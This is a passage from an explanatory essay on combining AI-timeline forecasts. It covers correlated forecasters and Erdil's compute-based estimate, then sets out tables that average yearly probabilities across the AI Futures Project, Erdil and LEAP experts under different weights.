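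Several more forecasts rely on METR's other main result, the trend in task length. It is the basis for the first row of the comparison table, one of the three methods in the AI Futures Project's August update, and LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this trend overstates what AI can do in real work. If he is right, all those forecasts are too early for the same reason.

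Forecasters also influence each other directly, so a chart of fifteen forecasters represents far fewer than fifteen independent opinions. The AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of five months for AI's help with coding, slower than Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Ryan Greenblatt's opinions. All three are on FutureSearch's tracker. In 2024 Lifland moved his own median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates.

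Erdil's forecast is valuable partly because it uses different evidence. Besides extrapolating revenue, he estimated when AI chips could match the computing power of the world's brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations per second in about 20 years, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains. This supports his 2045 median without using any AI benchmark. But the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a single brain is very uncertain, and $10 trillion a year is an enormous budget.

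AI systems are a newer source of forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, so anyone can get a good forecast cheaply. It is less clear whether they are as good at unusual questions. AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. "When will AI match human wages if nobody slows its development?" is a conditional question, and it also resolves much later than the questions AI forecasters have been shown to answer well.

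Epoch AI weighed methods in a similar way in its 2023 literature review of timelines for transformative AI, in which its staff rated three kinds of forecast. They preferred Cotra's biological anchors (median 2052) among models of what drives AI progress, a model by Tom Davidson (median after 2100) among those based on historical patterns, and a forecast by Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, (median 2043) among those based on judgement. Later that year, AI Impacts found that researchers' date for HLMI had moved up by 13 years. That is more than the nine years between Cotra's date and Samotsvety's, so the age of the forecasts mattered more that year than the choice between those two.

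### Averaging probabilities instead of dates

The simplest way to combine three forecasts for all desk work is to average their medians. The median is the end of 2027 in the AI Futures Project's November forecast, 2045 in Erdil's and 2057 in that of LEAP's experts, which gives an average of 2043.

Averaging the medians throws away most of the information. LEAP's median would affect the average in the same way whether its experts gave 2039 a 1% or a 20% chance. The method also fails if one forecaster gives less than a 50% chance that the milestone ever arrives, because that person has no median to average.

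A better way is to average the probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does with its respondents' curves. For Erdil and LEAP, the table uses smooth curves through their published figures. For the AI Futures Project, it uses 50% by the end of 2027, the middle of the group's range. The later figures in that column are assumptions.

| By | AI Futures Project | Erdil | LEAP experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
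| 2027 | 50% | 4% | 0% | 18% |
| 2030 | 75% | 15% | 2% | 31% |
| 2035 | 90% | 30% | 11% | 44% |
| 2040 | 93% | 41% | 22% | 52% |
| 2045 | 95% | 50% | 32% | 59% |
| 2050 | 95% | 57% | 40% | 64% |
| 2060 | 95% | 66% | 55% | 72% |

The combined forecast reaches 50% in 2039, four years before the average of the medians. The AI Futures Project has more influence on the early years because it puts nearly all of its probability before 2035, while the other two spread theirs over many decades. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from 2029 to 2065. That 36-year range fairly reflects how much the three disagree, which an average of medians would not show.

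Equal weights are only a starting point. The next table gives one forecast more weight than the others, and its last row leaves out the AI Futures Project.

| Weights (AI Futures Project / Erdil / LEAP) | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 42% | 62% | 2033 |
| Equal | 31% | 52% | 2039 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 27% | 49% | 2040 |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 24% | 45% | 2044 |
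| 0% / 50% / 50% | 9% | 32% | 2051 |

Changing the weights moves the median by 18 years and the chance by 2030 almost fivefold. Nearly all of the change comes from the weight on the AI Futures Project, while moving weight between Erdil and LEAP makes much less difference. A forecaster can estimate much of the chance by 2030 by multiplying 75% by the weight on the AI Futures Project. At a weight of 10%, that group's forecast contributes 7.5 percentage points, and the other two add about 8.

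The weights shouldn't depend on how many versions of a forecast there are. If someone added Kokotajlo's August forecast and Davidson's simple model as separate, equally weighted entries, three of the five forecasts would share much of the same reasoning and evidence, and the combined date would move several years earlier with little new information. It's safer to average related forecasts within a group and then divide the weight between groups.

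Forecasters should also make the adjustments for definition before they average. Unlike the other two forecasts, the AI Futures Project's 50% for 2027 assumes that nothing slows AI development. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out the milestone by then, its figure falls to 40% and the equally weighted average falls from 18% to 15%.
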